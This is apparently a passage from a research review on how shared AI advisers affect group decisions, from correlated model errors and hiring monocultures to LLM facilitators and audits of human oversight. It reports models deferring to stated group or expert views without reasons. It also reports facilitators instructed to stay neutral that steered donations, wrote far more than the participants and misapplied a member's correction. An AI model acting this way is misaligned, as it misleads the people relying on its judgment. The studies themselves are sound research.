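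The unaided trainees tended to misread the same scans. When one of them made a mistake, an average of 47 of the other 83 made it too, compared with 26 among trainees with the AI. The trainees also used the AI selectively, disagreeing with its diagnosis 23% of the time when it was right and 67% when it was wrong. The AI misdiagnosed only five scans, so the 67% figure might not hold for other scans.

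Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found the opposite. Advice from an AI made individuals more accurate and their answers more alike, and simulated groups of advised people did far worse than groups without AI. The two results are compatible if the effect on a group depends on how similar its members' mistakes were before the advice. A shared adviser can help people who already make the same mistakes, and it does the most harm when each person knows something that the others don't.

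None of these figures account for discussion. If one member with the right answer could always convince the rest, the panel with the adviser would be right 96.1% of the time, far better than an unaided vote, but an unaided panel that talked would be right 99.8% of the time. Discussion would reverse the comparison only if it made members better at recognising the adviser's mistakes. It can also make matters worse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* notes that social influence can amplify errors people already share. Experiments with real groups are needed to find out which happens, and the next section covers them.

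### Asking several models

If models tend to make the same errors, a committee that consults several of them gets fewer independent opinions than the number of models. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, which was better than the average model (about 67.5%) but about the same as the best one (71.8%).

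Human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar sets of questions. This comparison favors people, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, which made the majority of those annotators right by definition. The result for the models doesn't depend on this choice. On a different task with fixed right answers, the models were equivalent to 2.0 effective votes.

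Choosing models from different companies did little to help, as the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on a much larger scale. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers, so replacing old models with more accurate ones may leave a committee with less variety.

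Specialist questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

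Shared errors are most likely to mislead a committee when its advisers all agree. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time and all agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 98.5% of the time, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating too little disagreement as a warning sign, after allowing for easy questions. For example, five independent advisers with 80% accuracy would all agree only a third of the time.

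### Errors that models share with people

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked whether models' shared errors have spread to people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. An error was the probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

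The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 excluding the 154 questions whose answers they had probably learned in training. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro's figure is 1.3. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Their errors are measured against the same outcomes, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro compares the correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research. A fairer comparison would have used the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

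Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated the models' pull at 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), where 1 would mean that the forecasts had moved the whole way to the models' answers. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.023, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence on the forecasts. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy them.

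The third result is the most relevant to whether models add new bias. Spiro compared how far people and models overestimated events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, their overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, and both overestimated technology events by about 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, whereas copying would have produced a positive correlation. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases that people already had.

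This is plausible, but five subject areas are very few. The earlier correlation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the later one is based on 60 questions. The biases also didn't always match. On health questions, the models overestimated by 12 points, while people before ChatGPT underestimated by 2.

Even if Spiro is right, a bias that people already have can do further harm when it comes from a shared adviser. Members of a panel usually hold a common prejudice to different degrees, and those without it can outvote the others. If all five consult a model that has the same prejudice, fewer of them are left to object. Spiro's finding also affects the vote calculation, which assumed that an unaided panel does as well on the questions the adviser gets wrong as on the rest. If the same questions are hard for people and models, the unaided panel would have got some of those wrong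 anyway, and the adviser causes fewer of the errors than the calculation suggests.

### The same model at many organisations

Organisations that have no contact with each other can also make the same errors if they use the same model. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good engineer 20% of the time, independently, all ten will reject her about once in ten million cases. If all ten follow one model with the same 20% error rate, they will all reject her 20% of the time.

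Evidence from hiring gives some reason to doubt that models only repeat old human biases. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) cite earlier evidence that discrimination varied widely between employers, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could try another. They had ten open models choose between pairs of invented applicants, before and after post-training (fine-tuning and preference training). Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten.

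The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and the later share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Much of the extra agreement probably arose because the models got better at judging skills and experience, which employers want. But the models also all leaned against older applicants, and testing one employer's model can't show how many other employers use a model with the same bias.

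In simulations by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, almost everyone would have had an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some were doubtless unsuitable. But when all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the few the model favoured had several offers. Firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed their similarity.

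The best evidence from real decisions concerns an older kind of AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 employers that screened applicants with one vendor's online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison suggests that sharing a supplier can make employers' decisions more alike. It doesn't show how large this effect would be with generative models, which employers can instruct in different ways.

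### An adviser that knows what the group thinks

The vote calculation also assumes that the adviser answers without knowing the members' views. In practice, someone may tell it which candidate the panel prefers. *Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) tested what GPT-4o does with such information. The model chose between pairs of candidates for a long-haul pilot job, was told what others supposedly preferred, and then chose again.

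GPT-4o switched in 1,134 of 1,135 runs when eight other group members all preferred the other candidate, and in 40.2% of runs when only one did. With no information about other people's views, it changed its choice only about 1% of the time. One of the four candidates had won at least 99% of its pairings in that condition, so GPT-4o was giving up even choices it otherwise made almost every time.

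Some deference may be reasonable, since eight contrary opinions are evidence, but the prompt gave no reasons for them. Other models also defer, though less. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, that nine human experts had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it 37% of the time on reading questions, 39% on reasoning questions and 64% on moral questions. Without the experts, they were wrong on at most 12% of the reading and reasoning questions. They disagreed with the answer key more often on the moral questions even without the experts, so less of the 64% is due to the experts.

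An adviser that defers to the group can become more accurate but less useful. Suppose the adviser in the example first learns which answer the unaided majority prefers, and switches to that answer 40% of the time when it disagrees. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 81.5%, because the majority is right more often than the adviser. But when the panel is wrong, the adviser now contradicts it only 48% of the time, down from 80%. Arlinghaus and colleagues therefore recommend getting the model's assessment before it sees anyone else's.

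## What happened when groups used a model

The vote calculations left out discussion, but real panels talk before they decide. A model may join the discussion, answer questions during it or supply a ranking beforehand. Researchers have begun running experiments with whole groups to see what difference this makes.

### Testing a group instead of its members

The employer in the hiring example could test whether a facilitator would change whom its panels appoint. It could form 40 mock panels of five colleagues, give them all the same past applications and randomly choose which panels get the facilitator. It would have to assign the facilitator to whole panels, because if only some members had it, the others would still hear its points from them.

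The panel is also the unit to count. Members mostly agree once they have talked, so five final scores from one panel say little more than one score would. The formula for effective votes applies here too. If the members' final scores have a correlation of 0.8, five of them are worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent scores, and the 200 people on 40 panels are worth about 48. An analysis that counted all 200 as independent would produce far too many false alarms.

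Experiments on groups therefore need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of panels that appoint a woman, the employer would need nearly 390 panels with the facilitator and as many without. Measuring scores out of 100 instead of appointments reduces the number of panels needed, as does asking each member for a private score before the discussion. If panels' average scores before and after the discussion have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the number needed.

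Private scores from before the discussion also show whether it changed anything. Panels with the facilitator might favour men only because random assignment gave them members who already did. Members should also score privately afterwards, as in any experiment on advice.

The employer should then measure four results separately: what the panel decided, how closely its members agreed, how evenly they took part and how satisfied they were. Steering is a measurable shift in a group's decision caused by the model's presence, and a measure of agreement can miss it completely. Agreement is perfect whether all five members give an engineer 80 or all five give her 60, even if the model caused the difference.

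### Google DeepMind's charity experiment

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured all four in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited people online and had groups of three divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. The two studies had 879 participants in 293 groups, but a few people took part twice, so there were 846 different people.

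Each group completed three rounds, each with three of the charities. Members privately split a budget among the three, discussed the split in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final splits. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the real donation, so members had a reason to compromise.

In the larger study, 225 groups each had three rounds in random order, one without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitators. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model. One summarised members' views and pointed out common ground. The other, called "principles-based" in the paper, looked for problems such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and mostly responded with a question. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

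| | No facilitator | Summariser | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (out of 100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Members' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Unevenness (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Facilitator's words per round | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
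| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women | baseline | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

The agreement score is a rescaled version of Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement between members about each charity and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly more than discussion alone did. There was little room for improvement, because more than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect or near-perfect agreement. The result says little about a committee that starts out bitterly divided.

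The study was also slightly too small for its purpose. When the same groups experience two conditions, the number of groups needed is

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and z₂ the chance of detecting a real effect. Parisi and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19, which takes (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.19², or about 263 groups. They recruited enough people, but they had to discard a whole group whenever one member dropped out.

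The groups' decisions did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of a round's budget with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. The effect was small in dollars. If every group had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the study gave away. The sums would be larger if a ministry divided its grants this way.

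Participants preferred having a facilitator. They praised it for recapping the discussion, asking useful questions and making sure everyone was heard. People who said they cared how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). But two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people with no preference would pick a facilitated round two-thirds of the time, and only a larger share is evidence of a preference. The ratings people gave right after each round hardly differed.

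Parisi and colleagues describe an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator. This may be a little harsh, since a count of messages can't show whether a quiet member got a better hearing when the facilitator repeated their one remark. Still, members' own ratings of whether they felt heard didn't rise either. An organisation that judged the facilitator by asking people which meeting they liked best would have concluded that it worked and missed the change in who got the money.

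### How a restated proposal becomes an anchor

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals. An unusual split that a facilitator repeats can start to sound like the group's own position and anchor later suggestions.

A transcript from the smaller study (68 groups) shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One had given 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. Another had given the orphans nothing, but added "I can definitely change". The third wanted to favour animals but gave no figures. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the orphans should get anything. The first member then offered to raise each animal charity's share to 50%, and Gemini turned this into a formal proposal and asked the members to confirm it. They settled on 50/50/0 less than three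 minutes into the discussion.

The group might have reached the same result anyway. The first member volunteered to move, everyone liked animals, and Gemini asked whether anyone would argue for giving the orphans something, though it called this a "smaller symbolic percentage". A single transcript can illustrate the mechanism but can't show that the mechanism caused the shifts.

A little algebra shows what the mechanism would require. Suppose the members' average figure for a charity is *ā*, the facilitator repeats a proposal of *r*, and each member moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. The group's average then changes by

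*w*(*r* − *ā*)

If two members want to give the charity 30% and one wants to give it nothing, the average is 20%. If *w* is a quarter, repeating the zero lowers the average by 5 points, and repeating a 30 raises it by 2.5. A facilitator that repeated all three proposals equally often would have no effect on average. It steers the group only if it repeats proposals on one side more often or if members give those proposals more weight. The facilitator could well repeat an unusual figure more often, and members could well give it more weight.

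This fits the finding that the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied most. It doesn't explain why the women's fund lost money instead of gaining it. The facilitators' most frequent words in those discussions show that they often restated splits, but not whether they restated low figures for the fund more often than high ones. The questioner, whose job was not to summarise, also moved the money further than the summariser did, which is some evidence against this explanation. Asking for reasons could have hurt a charity whose work is harder to picture by drawing out doubts about it. In one discussion without a facilitator, a member called the women's fund "too vague".

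The analysis of steering was exploratory. Parisi and colleagues had planned to study agreement, preferences and participation, and found the shifts when they looked at each charity. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, so one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be unsurprising. Both results for the women's fund had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. But the p-values would be too small if the test treated the three members of each group as independent. The comparison also used only the final splits, so part of the gap could reflect what people wanted before the discussion.

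The paper's other example of steering is weaker. It reports that Gemini increased donations to an animal welfare charity in the smaller study. Every round of that study had a facilitator, so the comparison groups without one must have come from the larger study, whose participants may have preferred different charities. A convincing follow-up would name the charity and the expected direction of the shift in advance, then compare how far members moved from their own initial split of the money.

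Some of the influence in the smaller study was less subtle. The AI facilitators had only a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per round, about five times as many as the three people put together. In one discussion, GPT-5 mini opened with three splits, labelled A, B and C, before anyone had proposed anything, and one member answered "option b".

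Another member of that group wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% for aid to Sudan, but later asked for "40-40-20", which swapped the two figures when read in the facilitator's order. The member then clarified "20 for rainforest". GPT-5 mini did not apply the correction and calculated a compromise that gave the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%, when the correct figures were about 14% and 52%. Time ran out before anyone accepted the compromise, but a busy committee could easily have adopted it. The organisation can check a transcript for both problems by comparing the figures the facilitator repeated with those members proposed.

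### Groups with a right answer to find

Nobody can say what share the women's fund deserved, but researchers need a question with a right answer to test whether a model helps a group decide well. Many use a hidden-profile task, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Groups often fail these tasks because they spend their time on facts that everyone already knows.

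Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sports event. With each good fact counted as 1 and each bad fact as −1, the best city scored 6, the second-best 2 and the third 0. But the researchers divided the facts among the members so that each started with a sheet on which the second-best city looked best.

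Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. This may be because GPT-4o called on individual members more often than human facilitators did. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

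The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups and 30% of groups with a human facilitator. The differences were not statistically significant. With 70 groups in each condition, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6, relative to unaided groups.

Most groups had shared enough information to choose the best city. If they had added up the good and bad facts that someone mentioned, 63% of groups with GPT-4o and 60% of unaided groups would have chosen it. Instead, facts about the city they had liked at the start affected their choice nearly twice as strongly as facts about the best one. The facilitator got people to share more, but the groups mainly failed at weighing what they had shared.

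Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result. Their 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a professorship, who had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and everyone knew this rule. All members could see four of the attributes, and each could see two more that the others couldn't. The number of exceptional ratings on each member's sheet was:

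| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All facts together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A third of the groups had no AI facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. When someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against an early favourite. The facilitator intervened only if the best of these options scored more than 70 out of 100.

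All three members voted for candidate A in 15 of the 46 groups without help (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator. The increase of 24 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 41, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote. They set the exclusion rules in advance, but the comparison would still be biased if facilitation affected who gave up.

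"Correct consensus" requires a group to be both right and unanimous. Either kind of facilitator more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong. If 45% of unaided groups and 78% of facilitated ones were unanimous, which would fit those odds, then unanimous groups were right 72% of the time in both cases and the whole gain came from more agreement. Other figures would also fit, including some in which agreement became more accurate. The difference matters to a committee because a facilitator that only makes people agree will also help them agree on the wrong person.

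The transcripts leave it unclear whether facilitators helped groups choose candidate A by getting them to pool more facts. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly more than unaided groups, but did just as well as those with the shared one. In some groups, the facts revealed gave no member a reason to put A first, yet six of the 11 facilitated groups among them voted for A, compared with one of the eight unaided groups. These numbers are small, but pooling facts can't easily explain the difference.

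Members rated the shared facilitator above the private ones on nearly every question, although both led to equally good decisions. Some disliked the idea that a colleague's assistant was writing something different. Members rated the discussion itself about the same in all three conditions, so a survey of how the meeting went would not have revealed the improvement. Such a survey would not have revealed the steering in the charity experiment either.

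### A model that recommends a candidate

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested a model that gives its own opinion, unlike facilitators, which leave the choice to the group. 81 teams of students in Germany met face to face to choose one of four pilots for long-distance flights. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Some teams could question a GPT-3.5 chatbot called "Alex", which the researchers introduced as a member of the team.

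In 28 teams, Alex had all the facts that the three people had between them, and recommended the best pilot. In another 28, Alex took the place of the third person and had only that person's facts, which led it to recommend a wrong one. The researchers didn't tell any team how many of the facts Alex had. The remaining 25 teams had three people and no chatbot.

The fully informed Alex raised the share of correct decisions from 28.0% without a chatbot to 67.9%, but teams that used it had in effect received the answer. With the partly informed Alex, 28.6% of teams were right, about the same as without a chatbot and close to the 25% expected from guessing.

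The teams with the partly informed Alex mentioned 58% of the facts that only one team member held, compared with 39% in the teams without a chatbot, but they were no more accurate. In all eight teams that got the answer right, someone had preferred the best pilot before the discussion began. As in the experiment on cities, having more facts in the conversation didn't overcome people's first preferences.

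Teams followed good advice more often than bad advice. In the discussions the researchers analysed, 79% of teams chose the pilot recommended by the fully informed Alex, and 41% chose the one recommended by the partly informed Alex. Zercher and colleagues think people distrusted facts that none of them could confirm. If so, the teams that rejected the bad advice did so for a poor reason, because the facts were true and necessary, and only the recommendation was wrong.

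It's unclear how much the wrong recommendation influenced teams. Nine of 22 teams (41%) chose the wrong pilot that Alex recommended. Teams without a chatbot chose a wrong pilot 72% of the time, which would be 24% for each of the three wrong pilots if those choices were evenly spread. Alex may therefore have swayed some teams, but 22 teams are too few to distinguish 41% from 24% with any confidence. Alex may also have recommended a pilot whom the team already liked.

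### Why some groups gained and others didn't

The three experiments on hidden profiles had similar success rates without a model and very different ones with it.

| | Members' first preferences | What the model knew | What it did | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | All steered to the same wrong city | No facts about the cities | Prompted and summarised | 31% | 23% |
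| Córdova and colleagues | One member's facts favoured the right candidate | Attribute names, but no ratings | Prompted, summarised and challenged | 32.6% | 56.5% |
| Zercher and colleagues, full facts | Mostly wrong | Everything | Recommended the right pilot | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Zercher and colleagues, partial facts | Mostly wrong | One person's facts | Recommended a wrong pilot | 28.0% | 28.6% |

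The members' starting positions may explain much of this. A facilitator that gets everyone to speak is most useful when someone in the group has reason to argue for the right answer. Every group choosing a professor had one such member, while the groups choosing a city had none. A hiring panel whose members have all read the same misleading shortlist is more like the groups choosing a city, and may need new information more than a better discussion.

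The experiments also differed in what information the model had. The shared facilitator in the experiment on professors had no ratings, but its instructions listed which attributes each member alone could see, so it could prompt the right person to talk about funding or teaching. GPT-4o in the experiment on cities could only ask people in general whether they had anything to add. A real committee could supply such a list if its members have set roles, such as finance and safety, but often nobody knows who has the missing fact.

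A recommendation can help a group more than a prompt can, but its value depends more directly on what the model knows. The same chatbot helped greatly when it had all the facts and not at all when it had 60% of them, and the teams weren't told which version they had. Prompts are safer in this respect because the members still have to supply the answer. But prompts aren't neutral, even when facilitators are instructed not to recommend anything, as they were in the charity experiment.

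What an organisation can conclude from a shift in a group's decision depends on whether the question has a correct answer. Moving more groups towards candidate A was an improvement because A was the best candidate by a rule that everyone had accepted. There was no such rule for judging the shift of money away from the women's fund. Most committees face both kinds of question. A panel can check whether an engineer holds the required licence, but it has to judge shifts in the rest of its decision against its own stated priorities.

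The experiments also differed in model, group size and payment. Groups choosing a professor could earn a bonus for a correct unanimous vote, while those choosing a city got a flat payment. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the explanations above remain plausible guesses. Most participants were strangers who met once, with no boss present and no reputation to protect.

None of these experiments gave a facilitator a known bias and measured how much of it reached the group's decision, so the transfer ratio for a panel that talks is still unknown. An experimenter could measure it by instructing the facilitator to repeat points in favour of men more often in some panels and points in favour of women more often in others, then comparing both with panels that have a neutral facilitator. Until someone does, an employer can only estimate the ratio from the panel members' individual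 ratios and the vote calculation.

### Evidence from three companies

Unlike laboratory studies, field studies use colleagues and real business problems, but they often lack the controls that make a result interpretable. *Exploring collaborative decision-making* (Hao, Demir and Eyers, 2024) studied 14 people at three companies, one in Canada and two in China. The Cardiff University researchers gave them four problems, such as how a food delivery firm should enter the Irish market. Each group discussed its problem for 30 minutes, spent 30 minutes with answers from ChatGPT, and then discussed the problem again.

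The participants rated ChatGPT's "algorithmic bias" from 1 to 5, once for its first answers and once after what the paper calls a second round of training. The average rating rose on all four problems:

| Problem | First answers | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the Irish market | 3.19 | 3.69 |
| Transporting sand and aggregate | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| Entering the market for washed sand | 2.69 | 3.13 |
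| Marketing cosmetics for a shopping festival | 3.38 | 3.63 |

Hao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have fitted too closely to patterns in its training data, or reinforced existing biases. But the "training" appears to have been only a request to continue and show more insights, which doesn't retrain a model. The participants may instead have noticed more faults after reading more text. They also rated transparency and adaptability higher on every problem in the second round, so they may have started giving higher ratings in general.

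The ratings are a poor measure of bias. The rating sheet defined bias as a consistent lean towards one outcome or a departure from the true value, but nobody knew the true value of a plan for the Irish market. Only two people rated the answers on cosmetics. The participants' comments are more useful because they describe particular faults. One participant said the plan for Ireland overlooked the importance of meeting business partners face to face, a claim the company could check with people who work there.

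The paper also concludes that ChatGPT reduces people's own biases. Its ratings can't support this, because the researchers rated human bias only in the first discussion and the quality of collaboration only in the last. Even if they had rated human bias both times, any improvement could have come from spending another hour thinking about the same problem. A company repeating the study could test for this by randomly assigning half its groups to hold the second discussion without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

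## Testing whether human review corrects the bias

The groups in these experiments made the final decision, but a hiring panel's choice often needs approval. After the panel chooses an engineer, the head of department can sign the appointment or send it back. Many organisations rely on this kind of review to catch a model's mistakes, and European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A signature alone doesn't meet that definition, so the organisation has to find out what the head's review changes.

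### What a reviewer may do to a bias

A reviewer is most likely to remove the model's bias when she has information the model lacked. Suppose the model marks an engineer down for a two-year gap in her CV, but the head of department knows that the engineer spent those years on a confidential defence project. The head can restore the lost points. If the model makes the same mistake about every such gap, and the head recognises and corrects each one, the review removes the bias.

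Even a careful reviewer may let the bias through. Nobody could spot a 2-point advantage for graduates of a famous university by reading a single application. Each recommendation looks reasonable, so the reviewer can approve all of them and let the whole bias through. People who received simulated hiring advice let most of its bias through even when they could see the CVs.

A reviewer may also add bias. If the advice disappoints her, she may look harder for flaws in the applicant, and she will find some, because every applicant has them. Fair advice can then lead to biased appointments, even though she has recorded a sensible reason for each override.

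The same reviewer can correct half of the model's bias against women while adding a bias against foreign degrees, so the auditor has to measure the bias for each feature separately. Counting overrides won't help much, because a reviewer who overrides one recommendation in five might be catching the model's worst mistakes, changing cases at random or rejecting women the model recommended.

### Planting errors of known size

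According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, randomised trials should test human oversight for each high-risk use of AI, and nobody should use a system in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its bias. An employer can run a small version of such a trial by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

The auditor starts with past applications that a few experienced engineers have scored without the model's help. The auditor raises some of these scores by 10 points, lowers others by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. Reviewers who don't know about the changes then give each applicant a final score. The test includes accurate scores because a reviewer who changes every score may correct all the errors but will also make the accurate scores worse. The auditor uses past applications because it would be wrong to plant an error in a current applicant's file.

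The errors need to include both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. In an invented example, 100 scores are 10 points too low and 100 are 10 points too high, so the advice has no bias on average. Reviewers fix 40% of the low scores and 60% of the high ones and leave the rest unchanged. That leaves 60 low scores and 40 high ones, so the reviewed scores are too low on average.

| | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |
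|---|---|---|
| Scores before review | 100 | 100 |
| Scores that reviewers fix | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong scores that remain | 60 | 40 |
| Total remaining error | −600 points | +400 points |

The average error after review is

(−600 + 400) / 200 = −1 point

so the reviewers have turned unbiased advice into advice that is 1 point too harsh. For errors of size *d*, half in each direction, with correction rates *r* for low and high scores, the general formula is

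average bias = (*d* / 2) × (*r*_low − *r*_high)

and the bias is zero only if reviewers correct both kinds of error equally often.

These reviewers would look good in a report on accuracy, because they halved the average size of the errors from 10 points to 5. But the remaining errors harm the 60 applicants whose scores are still 10 points too low, while only 40 applicants still have scores 10 points too high. With 100 scores that started too low and 100 that started too high, the 20-point difference in correction rates has a 95% interval of about 6 to 34 points, which corresponds to an added bias of between −0.3 and −1.7 points. If only a handful of reviewers checked all the scores, the true interval would be wider.

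An average over everyone can also hide favouritism. Suppose the model scores 50 men and 50 women 10 points too low, and another 50 of each 10 points too high. If reviewers correct 60% of the men's low scores and 40% of their high ones, and do the reverse for women, men end up 1 point too high on average and women 1 point too low. The overall average error is then zero, even though the reviewers have created a 2-point gap between groups that the model treated alike.

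The same test can separate the bias that reviewers pass through from the bias they add. Let L₊ be the average error that remains where the advice was *d* points too high, and L₋ the average that remains where it was *d* too low. Then

share passed through = (L₊ − L₋) / 2*d*

bias added = (L₊ + L₋) / 2

In the example, L₊ is +4 and L₋ is −6, so reviewers left half of each error in place and took off a further point. The accurate scores help explain that extra point. If reviewers also took about a point off those, they are strict in general. If they left them alone, they notice overly generous scores more readily than overly harsh ones.

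Errors of 10 points are fairly easy to spot, and a reviewer who catches most of them may still miss a bias of 2 points, so the auditor should plant some small errors too. The auditor should also compare final scores instead of counting changes, because a reviewer who adds 3 points to a score that was 10 too low still leaves it 7 too low.

### Changing the label and taking the advice away

Reviewers might leave an error alone because a machine made it or because they tend to accept any score they are given. The auditor can find out which by telling half the reviewers that a model produced the score and the other half that a colleague did. If the second group corrects errors more often, reviewers are less careful when they believe a score came from a model. If both groups correct errors equally rarely, hiding the score's source would not help.

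The auditor also needs some reviewers who judge the same cases with no advice. If reviewers fix 60% of a model's errors but would have got 80% of those cases right unaided, the advice has made them worse on those cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made this comparison for legal claims about debts. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Reviewers checked whether each claim met requirements such as proof of who owned the debt. When they checked the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, unassisted reviewers were right 78% of the time and assisted ones 87%. But on the cases the AI got wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than unassisted ones. A court could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would want to know whose cases the AI gets wrong.

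### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise, a checklist that marked its five answers right or wrong, and a deliberately wrong suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was 3 points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was 3 points too high. Some teachers read that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system.

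The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one:

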